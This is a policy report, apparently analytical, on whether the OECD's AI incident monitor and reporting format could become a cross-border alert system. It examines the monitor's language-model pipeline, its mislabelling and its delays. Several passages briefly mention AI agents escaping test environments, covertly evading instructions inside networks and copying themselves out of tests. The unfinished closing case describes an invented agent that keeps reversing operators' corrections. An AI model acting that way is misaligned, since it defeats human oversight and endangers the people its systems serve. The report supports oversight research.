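# Could the OECD's AI incident monitor and common reporting framework become an international alert system?

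## What has the OECD built, and what would an alert system have to do?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly high-income democracies. Its staff collect statistics, compare national policies and draft standards, most of which are not legally binding. In 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has since built two tools for tracking AI that goes wrong. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public database that software compiles from news reports. The common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a 29-field format for describing an AI incident so that people in one country can understand a record from another.

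Governments might want a faster channel, through which one could warn the others of an AI emergency within hours. The two tools look like a natural place to start, since they already supply a vocabulary and a reporting form. How close they come to being an alert system depends on who runs them and what the OECD built them to do.

### The bodies behind the tools

The OECD takes its decisions in a Council of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. Below the Council, government delegates to the Digital Policy Committee deal with digital questions in general, and the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) deals with AI. According to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for its AI experts, this arrangement began with an informal group in 2018, which did the groundwork for the AI Principles. A standing network of experts followed in 2019, and in early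 2022 the committee turned the network's group on national AI policies into an official body, AIGO. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes the papers and runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the website that hosts the monitor.

The work on incidents is done a level lower, by the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents. The OECD set it up in January 2023 to develop definitions and a reporting format, and to work on the monitor. Its co-chairs in 2024 came from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US AI Safety Institute and Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, which gives the group weight but not authority. Under the terms of reference, expert groups only advise. They are not official OECD bodies and do not make official decisions or issue official guidance. Members are volunteers whom the OECD does not pay, and they commit at least about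 two and a half hours a month. The groups typically meet by video for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, though the OECD listed the incidents group as meeting every four to five, a pace that suits debate over definitions.

A second source of authority is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fifteen founding members launched in 2020 and which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union as members, all on an equal footing, including non-OECD countries such as India and Singapore. GPAI has its own Council, where ministers set its direction, and a Plenary that meets twice a year and approves the work programme. GPAI approved the reporting format in December 2024. The Digital Policy Committee had approved the definitions the format relies on in March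 2024, so the format has the approval of a wider group of governments than the definitions do.

### From a draft definition to a database

OECD experts began working on AI incidents in 2020, but the project took shape in 2022. In March of that year, officials and companies, including Google, Microsoft and several banks, met in Singapore to discuss a "Global AI Incident Tracker". In May the OECD asked AIGO what counts as an AI incident, who has to report one, to whom, with what incentive, and whether reporting should be compulsory. Participants in the discussions gave priority to the definition, and a draft was worked on at two informal workshops in July and August (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*).

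Two points from those consultations matter for early warning. Participants thought compulsory reporting might discourage companies from volunteering information, so that near misses (events that almost became incidents) would go unrecorded. Experts also expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI, and fewer from industry. Victims' reports are good evidence, but they come after the harm has happened.

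The stocktaking paper appeared in October 2023, and the OECD released a beta version of the monitor the same week. In its launch post, the OECD said it built the monitor to supply evidence for policy and regulatory decisions and to inform the work on a common reporting framework. Its long-run aim was a tool that would pool standardised information about AI incidents worldwide, but none of these purposes involved notifying anyone.

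The definitions followed in May 2024 and the reporting format nine months later. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the format as support for international monitoring and as a possible basis for both voluntary and compulsory reporting. It specifies the data, leaves other interfaces free to adapt the format, and invites national authorities to try it, but gives no guidance on what anyone should do after an incident. Progress on the questions of May 2022 has therefore been uneven. The OECD has settled what counts as an incident in some detail and wants anyone to be able to report one, but which office in which government should receive the report is still undecided.

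By 3 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 records. It still carried a "Beta" label and the subtitle "automated media discourse monitor", with a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The monitor still uses the 2024 definitions. Software uses some of the reporting format's criteria to tag news stories, but people cannot yet file reports through the monitor. The OECD announced an open submission process in 2023 and again in 2025, but *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still lists it as in development.

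Analysts and officials do use the monitor. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its records into 14 themes and tracks which themes gain or lose press attention. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, cited a rise in media-reported incidents and hazards from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a 4 December 2026 post on the OECD's blog by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, links to an October record about AI agents that escaped their testing environments, which is the kind of use in policy writing that the monitor is meant for.

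(The OECD also runs a Hiroshima reporting framework, the subject of the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Companies use it to describe how they manage risk in general. It is not a form for individual incidents.)

### What counts as an incident, and how bad is it?

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to at least one of four harms, directly or indirectly:

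- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These categories are broad. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and damage to a person's reputation falls under rights. Training a model on proprietary material can be an incident even before anyone uses the model.

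The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes an everyday case in which a man who lived in Atlanta spent ten days in jail because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a handbag theft in Louisiana.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. A self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction but hits nobody, the 2023 stocktaking paper would have classed that as a near miss. This was a separate tier for cases where luck, not a safety measure, prevented the harm. The 2024 definitions count near misses as hazards.

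That simplified the vocabulary, but the same label now covers both dangerous events that happened and general worries. In the first two days of December 2026, the monitor classified as hazards both an AI-driven cyberattack on two Greek ministries, which defenders stopped, and a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could end in human extinction. An alert system would have to notify a duty officer of the attack but not the interviews.

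Above and around these two basic terms, Perset and Aranda build a severity ladder.

| Step | Has harm occurred? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No | An incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious hazard | No | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| Incident | Yes | Any of the four harms |
| Serious incident | Yes | A death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; a serious breach of rights; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
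| Disaster | Yes | A serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may outstrip its ability to cope |

The OECD's definitions rank harm but do not measure urgency. Disruption of infrastructure, for instance, counts as a serious incident on that ground only if it is irreversible, which people usually find out late. The useful category for early warning is probably "serious hazard", which covers events that could lead to grave harm while there may still be time to prevent it. However, Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to decide what "serious" means. That is reasonable in a definition that dozens of governments have to accept, but an alert needs a trigger that sender and recipient understand in the same way, and the OECD definitions do not supply one.

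### Monitoring, reporting and alerting

All three activities pass on information about bad events, but they differ in who sends it, who receives it, how fast it moves and what it is for. A good version of one therefore won't necessarily grow into another.

| Activity | Who speaks | To whom | How fast | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An observer, usually working from public sources | Anyone who consults the records | Days to years | To find patterns and inform policy |
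| Incident reporting | Someone who knows of the event, such as a developer, a user or a victim | A body that collects reports | Hours to months, depending on the rules | To learn, investigate or enforce |
| Alerting | An office with authority to warn | Named recipients who have to act | Minutes to hours | To limit harm while the event is still unfolding |

Suppose an AI agent under test at a company in one country gets into hospital networks in another. With monitoring, newspapers report the story on Thursday, and a database has a record of it by Monday. With incident reporting, the company writes to its national regulator within the legal deadline, and the regulator opens a file. Only an alert helps the patients on the night of the intrusion. A duty officer in the company's country phones a counterpart in the hospitals' country that night, passes on the network addresses involved and recommends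 cutting a particular connection.

Under this division, AIM is a monitoring tool. The OECD calls it "real-time", but the software runs once a day on events that are one to four days old. The common reporting framework would count as incident reporting if a body were collecting reports in that format. Neither is an alert system, and a faster database would not become one, because there would still be no one to receive the alerts.

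The activities can support one another, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries on features such as who sends and receives reports, whether the law requires them, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. For alerting, the last of these matters most. A report can trigger an alert if someone reads it immediately and has a duty to pass it on, but otherwise it waits in a queue.

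In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*. The pilot would start with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said that talks between experts would follow but gave no timetable. The OECD already has categories it could offer, but it has less to offer on secure reporting because its monitor draws on published news and displays the results publicly. Even a successful pilot would not be an alert system unless the participating governments also agreed to act on urgent reports as they came in.

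### Seven tests for an alert system

An alert channel between governments has to pass seven tests, and strength on one does not make up for failure on another. For example, even a perfectly drafted warning fails if the office that receives it is unstaffed.

1. An early source. Somebody close to the event, most likely the developer or the operator of an affected system, has to speak up before the press does.
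2. Checking. Someone competent has to judge within hours whether the event is real and how sure anyone can be. False alarms cost money, and they teach recipients to ignore the next message.
3. A usable message. The recipient needs to know which system is involved, what it is doing, who is exposed and what to do now. The sender must be free to leave blanks and fill them in later.
4. A named recipient at all hours. Each government needs a contact point, an office that it has named to send and receive alerts, with staff on duty at night and at weekends and the standing to rouse others.
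5. Confidentiality. Early warnings may contain unpatched weaknesses, company secrets or intelligence. The experts whom the OECD consulted in 2022 already saw that voluntary reporting depends on trust, given the risk to reputations, and a sender who expects publication will tend to wait.
6. The right participants. The channel has to include the countries where frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) do their work, as well as the countries where the harm could land.
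7. A mandate. Governments have to authorise a body to run the channel, pay for it, and permit or oblige their own offices to use it, all before the first emergency.

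## How does the monitor turn news into incident records, and what does it miss?

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial news intelligence platform that collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. The OECD says on its methodology page that the platform collects more than 150,000 articles a day, but in its 2023 launch post it gave 150,000 as the number of news sources and put the daily total at over a million stories. AIM can't record an incident until a newsroom has published a story about it, so what it covers and how early depend on journalists.

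In November 2024, the OECD switched the monitor from traditional machine learning to a method in which large language models make nearly all the decisions. One of the old tools, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, scored how negative an article sounded from its first five sentences. The OECD has been relabelling its older records with the new method.

### One event, step by step

Suppose an AI dispatch system at a Portuguese ambulance service sends crews to the wrong addresses for three hours on a Monday night, and a heart patient who waited too long ends up in intensive care. This invented event follows the steps on the OECD's methodology page.

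By Tuesday afternoon a local newspaper, a national daily and a broadcaster's website have covered the story. Event Registry groups their articles into one event and tags the event with the concepts found in them. The monitor's software retrieves only events with an AI-related tag, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "facial recognition". If all three reporters had written about a "computer fault", the software would probably not have retrieved the event, and no later step would have recovered it.

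Language models then classify each event using Event Registry's summary. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The ambulance summary mentions a patient in intensive care, so GPT-4o labels the event an incident.

The same two models also classify each article from its own text, and the event gets the most common label. The local reporter has talked to the patient's family, so that article counts as an incident. The other two outlets quote an official who says the fault could have killed people, so the models classify both articles as hazards, and the event becomes a hazard by two votes to one. The OECD illustrates the rule with a similar two-to-one vote. Voting guards against a misleading event summary, but it also gives a rewritten press release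 the same weight as original reporting. In the first hours of an emergency, many outlets have little information beyond official statements.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the record's title and summary and fills in tags such as the type of harm, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles from different outlets, which the software chooses by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model does this once, when the record enters the database. If the hospital announces on Friday that the patient has died, the software can still attach the new articles, but the summary will be the one written earlier in the week.

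The software also checks whether the database already contains the event. It converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares the lists by cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, this is *a · b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The software finds the ten existing records closest to the new summary and uses o3-mini to check whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the software creates a new record.

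A week later the health ministry reveals that the same fault hit two other ambulance services. For an official in another country this is the most important news so far, because it means the fault lies in a product that other services may have bought. But the software collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The database could then hold one hazard and one incident with no link between them.

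### How many records, and how late?

The OECD built the delay of one to four days into the daily run to give news outlets time to cover an event and Event Registry time to cluster the coverage. Tuesday's stories about the ambulances would therefore become a record between Wednesday and Saturday, although the fault was over by Tuesday morning. The OECD could run the software every hour, but the vote would then be based on one or two articles and the summary on what the first reporter had found out. The delay is reasonable for a research database because it makes the records better.

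The OECD's methodology page gives conflicting figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor identifies each day. The OECD writes there that the software analyses about 1,000 AI events a day, "resulting in around 10 AI incidents or hazards", but a few lines later it gives an average of 30 a day. The lower figure fits the 324 a month that Cormann quoted for 2025, which is just under 11 a day. Neither fits the recent growth of the database. The OECD's site showed about 15,346 records in late May 2026 and about 19,565 on 3 December, an increase of roughly 22 a day if the OECD added few old events in between. If the software still analyses about 1,000 events a day, about one in 45 now becomes a record.

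The model names come from the methodology page as of September 2025, and the OECD has adjusted the classifier since then. Each record carries a short machine-written explanation of its label. By October 2026, a category called "beneficial use" was appearing in these explanations, though it is not on the methodology page. Records from May suggest why such a category might be useful. That month the OECD's monitor listed as an incident a Brazilian system that had reduced motorcycle accidents, on the grounds that fewer accidents meant "harm reduction to people, fitting the definition of an AI Incident". It also listed as a hazard a plan by Spain's football league to use AI to grade referees.

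### What the records are like

The OECD states on its methodology page that it "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of the news it draws on, that records may contain errors and omissions, and that including a story does not endorse it. The summaries and explanations are tagged "AI generated". The site's subtitle now mentions "media discourse", whereas in May 2026 it was still "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". The new wording is more accurate, because the software detects that the press is discussing something.

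The records from a single day show how much that matters for early warning. Late in November 2026, eight records dated 27 November stood at the top of the OECD's monitor. Six were hazards:

- a researcher's prediction of catastrophe by 2027;
- a JP Morgan forecast of job losses;
- a Bank of Japan official's remarks on cybersecurity;
- a German regulator's warning to banks about cyberattacks;
- the Pentagon's work on vehicles that identify targets automatically;
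- an AI-generated video in which Iranian state media threatened American companies.

The two incidents each covered many events. One was about deepfakes throughout Brazil's election campaign, and the other was about a rise in data breaches in South Korea, which the summary dated to 2023. None of the eight entries described a single event that was still unfolding and that another government could help stop.

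Some labels are wrong under the OECD's own definitions. South Korea's health ministry investigated a jump in perfect scores on medical exams and found no evidence of cheating with AI, but the monitor filed the inquiry as a hazard. In October, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian data centres, and the monitor listed the strikes as an AI incident, although the drones had hit the AI systems and the systems had not caused the harm. Such errors do little damage when people use the database to study broad patterns, but each would be a false alarm in an alert system.

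The merging step failed on one of the biggest security stories of the autumn. In October 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The monitor had two records for the story at the same time, with no link between them. One, dated 21 October, classed it as an incident and reported that websites had been shut down around the world and that state-backed hackers were at work. The other, dated the next day, classed it as a hazard and reported no actual breaches. The records may differ only because the model summarised different articles, but an official deciding whether to take a tax portal offline would need to know which was right.

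Records can also get names wrong. In a May record about Japanese cybersecurity policy, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appears as "Claude Mutos", presumably because the name was converted into Japanese and back. A search for the correct name could miss this record. The tags are also a poor guide to urgency. In the May records, the severity tag only repeated the label, "AI incident" or "AI hazard", and by October it had disappeared from the display. The higher levels of the OECD's severity scale, "serious incident" and "disaster", would be the obvious filter for an alert system, but the newest records in May, October and November did not use them.

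### Seventy-seven records, three cases

The most useful outside check on the monitor comes from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* examines how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and whether the problem was getting worse. The researchers filtered AIM's records for American events that involved chatbots or generated content and led to death, injury or psychological harm. Among these, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

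Removing duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern rather than a particular event) left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Lawsuits seem to explain some of the duplicates. A death makes the news when it happens, when the family sues, and when the company responds, and under the four-day window each round of coverage can become a new record.

Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues then estimated that conversations in which users raised suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those the chatbot handled badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share handled badly therefore fell from roughly 60% to a third, even as the number of matching records in AIM rose almost tenfold. These estimates are rough because they extend one company's data to the whole market, and the researchers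 give them only medium confidence. Still, a government judging the trend from the monitor's counts would have concluded that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous per conversation, when they had probably become safer.

Self-harm is only one topic, and it is hard to count from news reports because most bad conversations never become news, so these results don't give an error rate for the whole monitor. But the causes that Mengesha and colleagues identify, the short window and the composite stories, are not specific to self-harm. The record of the South Korean data breaches is a composite story, and the PHP records are duplicates.

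### What never gets in

The monitor also misses many incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that incidents in the media and in academic papers are "likely to be only a small subset" of the total, and describes the monitor as a reality check on the definitions and "not the final product".

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable. Someone has to recognise that an AI system caused it, someone has to keep a record, and the record has to reach a person who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definitions. If each filter let through 80% of the events that reached it (an invented figure), only about 26% would enter the database, since 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

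Some kinds of event also pass through the filters more easily than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an articulate English-speaking customer is very likely to get through, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with few technology reporters probably won't. In between, Mengesha and colleagues place events that people notice and record but do not readily disclose, including terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons. This may be the most troubling gap for an alert system, because governments would keep out of the newspapers some of the events they would most want to warn one another about.

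The monitor is also weak on technical failures. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly work against the wishes of the people they serve, argues that news-based databases are poorly suited to tracking this behavior. Reporters prefer new, emotive stories with a human victim and measurable harm. An AI agent that evades its instructions inside a company's network gives them no such story until it causes damage.

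Even when such a story reaches the press, the article seldom contains what a responder would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that news-sourced databases such as AIM lack logs of what the agent did, details of the system, and information about the tools it could use. The paper says these databases have enough high-level information to identify trends. But a technician who has to stop the same agent in another network needs the logs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a specialised database for agent failures, likewise finds that AIM records harm, severity, people affected and place, but has no explicit fields for how the agent went wrong.

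The way journalists frame stories also affects the records. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM for American records from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among those affected, and found 600, backed by 6,744 news reports. The monitor classed 35% of these records as future threats, compared with 25% of its records overall. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. These shares may reflect how journalists write about AI and jobs as much as what was happening in workplaces. Ledford concluded that reliance on news risks over-representing some sectors and makes the evidence depend on how reporters present it. The data predate the current software, so the percentages may have changed, but the monitor still relies on news.

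### Tracking attention

The OECD's February 2026 paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, shows what the OECD thinks analysts can safely do with the records despite these gaps. Its analysts tracked the share of coverage over time for each of 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took a growing share, some came and went, and some declined.

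The title limits the claim to what is "reported by the media". Using shares rather than raw counts removes the general growth in AI news, which would otherwise push every line upwards, but it also means that a declining theme may still be getting worse. If privacy accounted for 30 of 100 records one year and 45 of 300 the next (invented numbers), its share would halve while the number of cases rose by half. On the monitor's front page, the OECD similarly cautions that incidents overall have lately been getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

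Used this way, the monitor can help a government decide what to prepare for. If coverage of AI-driven cyberattacks keeps growing relative to other themes, a ministry might reasonably assign more staff to them the following year. But it takes months of records for a pattern to appear, so this method can't help a government respond to an attack as it happens.

### The human-edited alternative

The best-known alternative to AIM is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. It collects alleged harms and near harms from AI systems, mostly by hand. Contributors submit articles they have read about incidents, and human editors decide whether to accept each article and which incident to file it under. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

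| | AIM | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| How a story gets in | Software scans a news feed every day | A contributor submits it |
| Who classifies it | Language models | Human editors |
| Records in spring 2026 | 14,530, including 5,312 hazards | 1,460 |
| US chatbot self-harm, 2025 | 77 matches, 3 distinct cases | 12 matches, 6 of them individual cases |

The last row shows that the database with a tenth of AIM's records contained more individual cases of the harm that Mengesha and colleagues were looking for. The two searches used somewhat different filters, so the exact ratio means little, but the result suggests that AIM's size is a poor guide to how much it covers.

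The human-edited AI Incident Database is far slower. In mid-September 2026, its latest additions included a medical transcription error that Australia's ABC had reported in August, a knife attack in Zurich from October 2024, and a Kansas police officer's misuse of licence-plate readers that a local station had covered in October 2022. All three are worth having in a historical record, but they were added too late to warn anyone.

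The AI Incident Database also has blind spots. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which uses the database to study who takes responsibility after AI harms, notes that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost exclusively from English-language reports. AIM has wider coverage and doesn't need volunteers to notice incidents. In the last week of November, its newest records covered events in Brazil, Estonia, Portugal, South Korea and Ukraine. Governments that wanted to scan the news for trouble would need AIM's reach and speed, along with editors like those at the AI Incident Database.

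### Why the news makes a poor alarm

Suppose governments nevertheless set up the monitor's software to alert every national government whenever it classified an event as an ongoing AI emergency. How often would those alerts be correct?

The answer depends mostly on how rare emergencies are. The software analyses about 1,000 AI events a day, or 365,000 a year. The other figures here are assumptions, because nobody has published an error rate for this task. Say that 12 of those events are true emergencies, that the software catches 95% of them, and that it raises a false alarm on only 1% of everything else. That would be an impressive classifier. It would produce:

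- true alarms: 12 × 0.95 ≈ 11 a year;
- false alarms: (365,000 − 12) × 0.01 ≈ 3,650 a year.

A government would receive ten false alarms a day and a real one about once a month, so only about 0.3% of the alarms would be true. The software would be right about 99% of ordinary events, but there are so many of these events that errors on the other 1% would far outnumber the real emergencies.

Better software would help, up to a point:

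| False positive rate | False alarms a year | False alarms per true one | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,650 | 320 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 365 | 32 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 37 | 3 | 24% |

Language models newer than the ones the OECD named in 2025 might well move the monitor to a lower row of this table. To reach the bottom row, the software could make only one mistake in 10,000 ordinary events, using only news articles as evidence. On the first morning, an article about a cyberattack that defenders stopped can look much like one about an attack that is still spreading. If the reporter didn't know whether the attack had been stopped, even a better model couldn't extract that fact from the article.

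The 95% detection assumption is also generous, since it applies only to emergencies that are already in the news feed. For 95% of all emergencies to get through the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, each filter would have to pass more than 99% of those that reach it, and nothing about press coverage of AI so far suggests a rate close to that.

Improving the monitor's accuracy would not make the news arrive earlier. By the time three outlets have reported on the ambulances, the ambulance service has known about the problem for hours, and the company that supplied the software may have known for longer.

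### The case for scanning the news anyway

An analyst could review the monitor's flags before any alert goes out. Ten flags a day is far too many to wake ministers for, but an analyst could check them in two and a half hours, at 15 minutes each. If we again make assumptions, this time that the analyst would dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 95% of the true ones, about 11 true warnings and 37 false ones would go out in a year. That is less than one a week, with nearly one in four of them real, and many emergency services would accept that rate. The software already exists, so the main cost would be staffing the analyst's post, including weekends.

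Public health agencies work in roughly this way. They have scanned the news for signs of disease since the 1990s, because local papers sometimes report a strange illness before the authorities do, or are willing to. On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a public notice on the city health commission's website. Its system for scanning open sources also picked up a post about the cluster on ProMED, an online disease-reporting network. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

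In the Wuhan case, scanning gave the WHO a second source, so it could question China without waiting for China to come forward. This was useful because the WHO knew whom to ask. Under the International Health Regulations, each country must have a contact point that the WHO can reach at all times, and a government asked to verify a report must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. China's substantive answer took longer, even though the request was made under a treaty. An OECD analyst who spotted a worrying story about an AI system would have no such contact point to call, and no rule would oblige anyone to answer.

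The comparison is also limited because only some AI harms leave traces that outsiders can see, as an outbreak does with full waiting rooms and worried relatives. TIME cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia responded by blocking it. The images were in public view, so the problem could become known without a report from the company. A news scan could pick up events like this quickly enough to be useful, and it would also provide a check on a developer that played down the problem.

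If a model copies itself out of a test environment, or an agent moves through a hospital's network, reporters may find no evidence of it until the damage is done. Only the developer's engineers or the hospital's security staff could give a warning in time.

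## What does the common reporting format ask for, and could it carry an urgent alert?

An engineer or security officer who spots an AI emergency before the press does still has to describe it in a form that a stranger in another country can use. The OECD's common reporting framework is the natural candidate. Dozens of governments have approved it through GPAI, and two standards bodies are building on it. Whether it would work for an urgent alert depends on its fields, most of which come from databases.

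### From 88 criteria to 29

Perset and colleagues started from four existing resources with a total of 168 criteria: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems (37), the AI Incident Database (two sets of labels, with 70 and 18), the OECD's portal of product recalls (16) and AIM (27). Their working list had 88, presumably because many of the criteria overlapped.

Ten of the 88 listed criteria went into the format because they appeared in at least three of the four resources. From the same list, Perset and colleagues then added 19 "complementary" criteria that they judged essential and that the ten did not cover. They sorted all 29 into eight dimensions, five of them borrowed from the classification scheme.

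| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Fields in the final format (required ones in italics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | *title*, *description*, *how the AI system is related*, *submitter*, *supporting material*, date of first known occurrence, countries, system name and version, developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | *severity*, *harm type*, amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use |
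| People and planet | 10 | 3 | affected groups, effects on human rights, related OECD AI Principles |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | link to the model, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | task, level of autonomy |
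| Other information | 6 | 3 | actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

Technical detail was cut the most. The format keeps only four of the 25 candidate items about data and models, and three of those are checkboxes with room for a short explanation. This keeps the form manageable for people who aren't engineers.

The rule about recurrence also made a field such as "is this still happening?" unlikely to be included, because it would have had to appear in three of the four resources, and none of them is a format for emergency messages. Two are databases of events that were already public, one sorts AI systems into types, and one lists products that authorities have already recalled. Perset and colleagues could have added the field through the complementary route, but they used that route for things like the submitter's identity and the amount of harm.

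### Seven required answers

A valid report needs only the seven italicised fields. The title and description are open text, and the submitter can type supporting material, paste links or upload files. The submitter picks the type of harm from a list that includes physical and psychological harm and damage to reputations and critical infrastructure, and rates severity on the OECD's own scale, from hazard to disaster.

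The field on how the AI system relates to the incident takes more thought to fill in. It offers six categories, and submitters can tick several. Three cover direct links, where the system caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have, like a fraud detector that misses suspicious transfers. The other three cover overreliance or deliberate misuse, human error (such as a driver stopping a self-driving car from swerving away from a collision), and systems that work as intended but break the law.

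The other 22 fields are optional, including the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the company that made it and any action taken. Someone could therefore submit a valid report without naming the product or giving the place or date of the harm. Country is in the format because it is one of the ten criteria that recur across the source databases, but recurring there was not enough to make a field compulsory.

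This leniency makes sense because the format is meant for anyone, including victims, who often know little about the system that harmed them. The OECD gives the example of a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as Brad Pitt. She could have described what happened, but she probably couldn't have named the model that made the videos, so a form that required the name would have excluded her. A duty officer, though, would ask for the system, the place and the time before almost anything else.

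### A yardstick from emergency warning

Other fields have long had formats for urgent messages. One of the best established is the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which covers emergencies from thunderstorms to missing children. More than 130 emergency managers and technical experts began work on it in 2001, after a US National Science and Technology Council report called for a standard way to relay warnings. They tested drafts before OASIS, a standards consortium, adopted the first version in 2004. This report uses OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010).

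A CAP message has an outer part, like an envelope, and usually at least one block of information inside. The envelope has six required entries:

- an identifier for the message;
- an identifier for the sender;
- the time of sending;
- a status, which separates real alerts from exercises and tests;
- a message type, such as a new alert, an update or a cancellation;
- a scope, which is public, restricted or private.

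The information block adds a broad category, the type of event, and codes for urgency, severity and certainty. For urgency, "immediate" means that people should act now and "expected" means that they should act within the hour. For certainty, "likely" means a probability above about 50%. The sender can also choose "unknown" for any of the three codes.

A sender can therefore fill in all eleven entries within minutes of noticing a problem. Most of the entries specify how the recipient should handle the message, and none requires an explanation of what went wrong.

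| What the recipient needs to know | OECD format | CAP |
|---|---|---|
| When it began, and when the sender wrote | Date of first known occurrence, optional; no time of sending | Time of sending, required; expected start, optional |
| Whether it is still going on | No field | Urgency, required ("past" means nobody needs to act any more); expiry time, optional |
| How sure the sender is | No field | Certainty, required |
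| Who is exposed | Affected groups, countries, infrastructure and breadth of deployment, all optional | Area and audience, optional |
| What to do now | No field | Type of response and instructions, optional |
| Who sent it | Role, affiliation and email, required; no means of verification | Unique sender identifier, required; digital signature, optional |
| Who may see it | No field | Scope, required |
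| Whether it replaces an earlier message | No field | Identifier and message type, required; reference to earlier messages, optional |
| Whom to call back | Submitter's email, required | Contact, optional |
| Which AI system, and how it failed | Several fields, mostly optional | No field |

CAP is weaker than the OECD format in some ways. It makes the instructions and the contact optional, though these are arguably the two most useful parts of an alert, whereas the OECD format requires an email address. CAP also has no fields for information about AI systems. Neither format has a field for when someone detected the problem.

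The biggest difference between the two formats is that CAP grades urgency, while the OECD's severity scale ranks only harm. Suppose researchers find a flaw that could let criminals take over a hospital's AI system, and the supplier plans to fix it next month. In a second case, criminals are exploiting the same flaw tonight but have not yet hurt anyone or disrupted anything. Both could be "serious hazards" on the OECD scale. In CAP, the urgency would be "future" for the first and "immediate" for the second, so a duty officer could see which to deal with first.

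### A report about a waterworks

The problem is easier to see in a filled-in form than in a list of fields, so this section uses an invented case. TapWarden, an AI agent made by a Finnish company, controls chlorine dosing at about sixty waterworks in Finland, Estonia and Sweden. On the afternoon of Friday, 12 March 2027, the company sends all of them an update. At one Estonian plant, the agent starts raising the dose and changes the setting back whenever the operators correct it.

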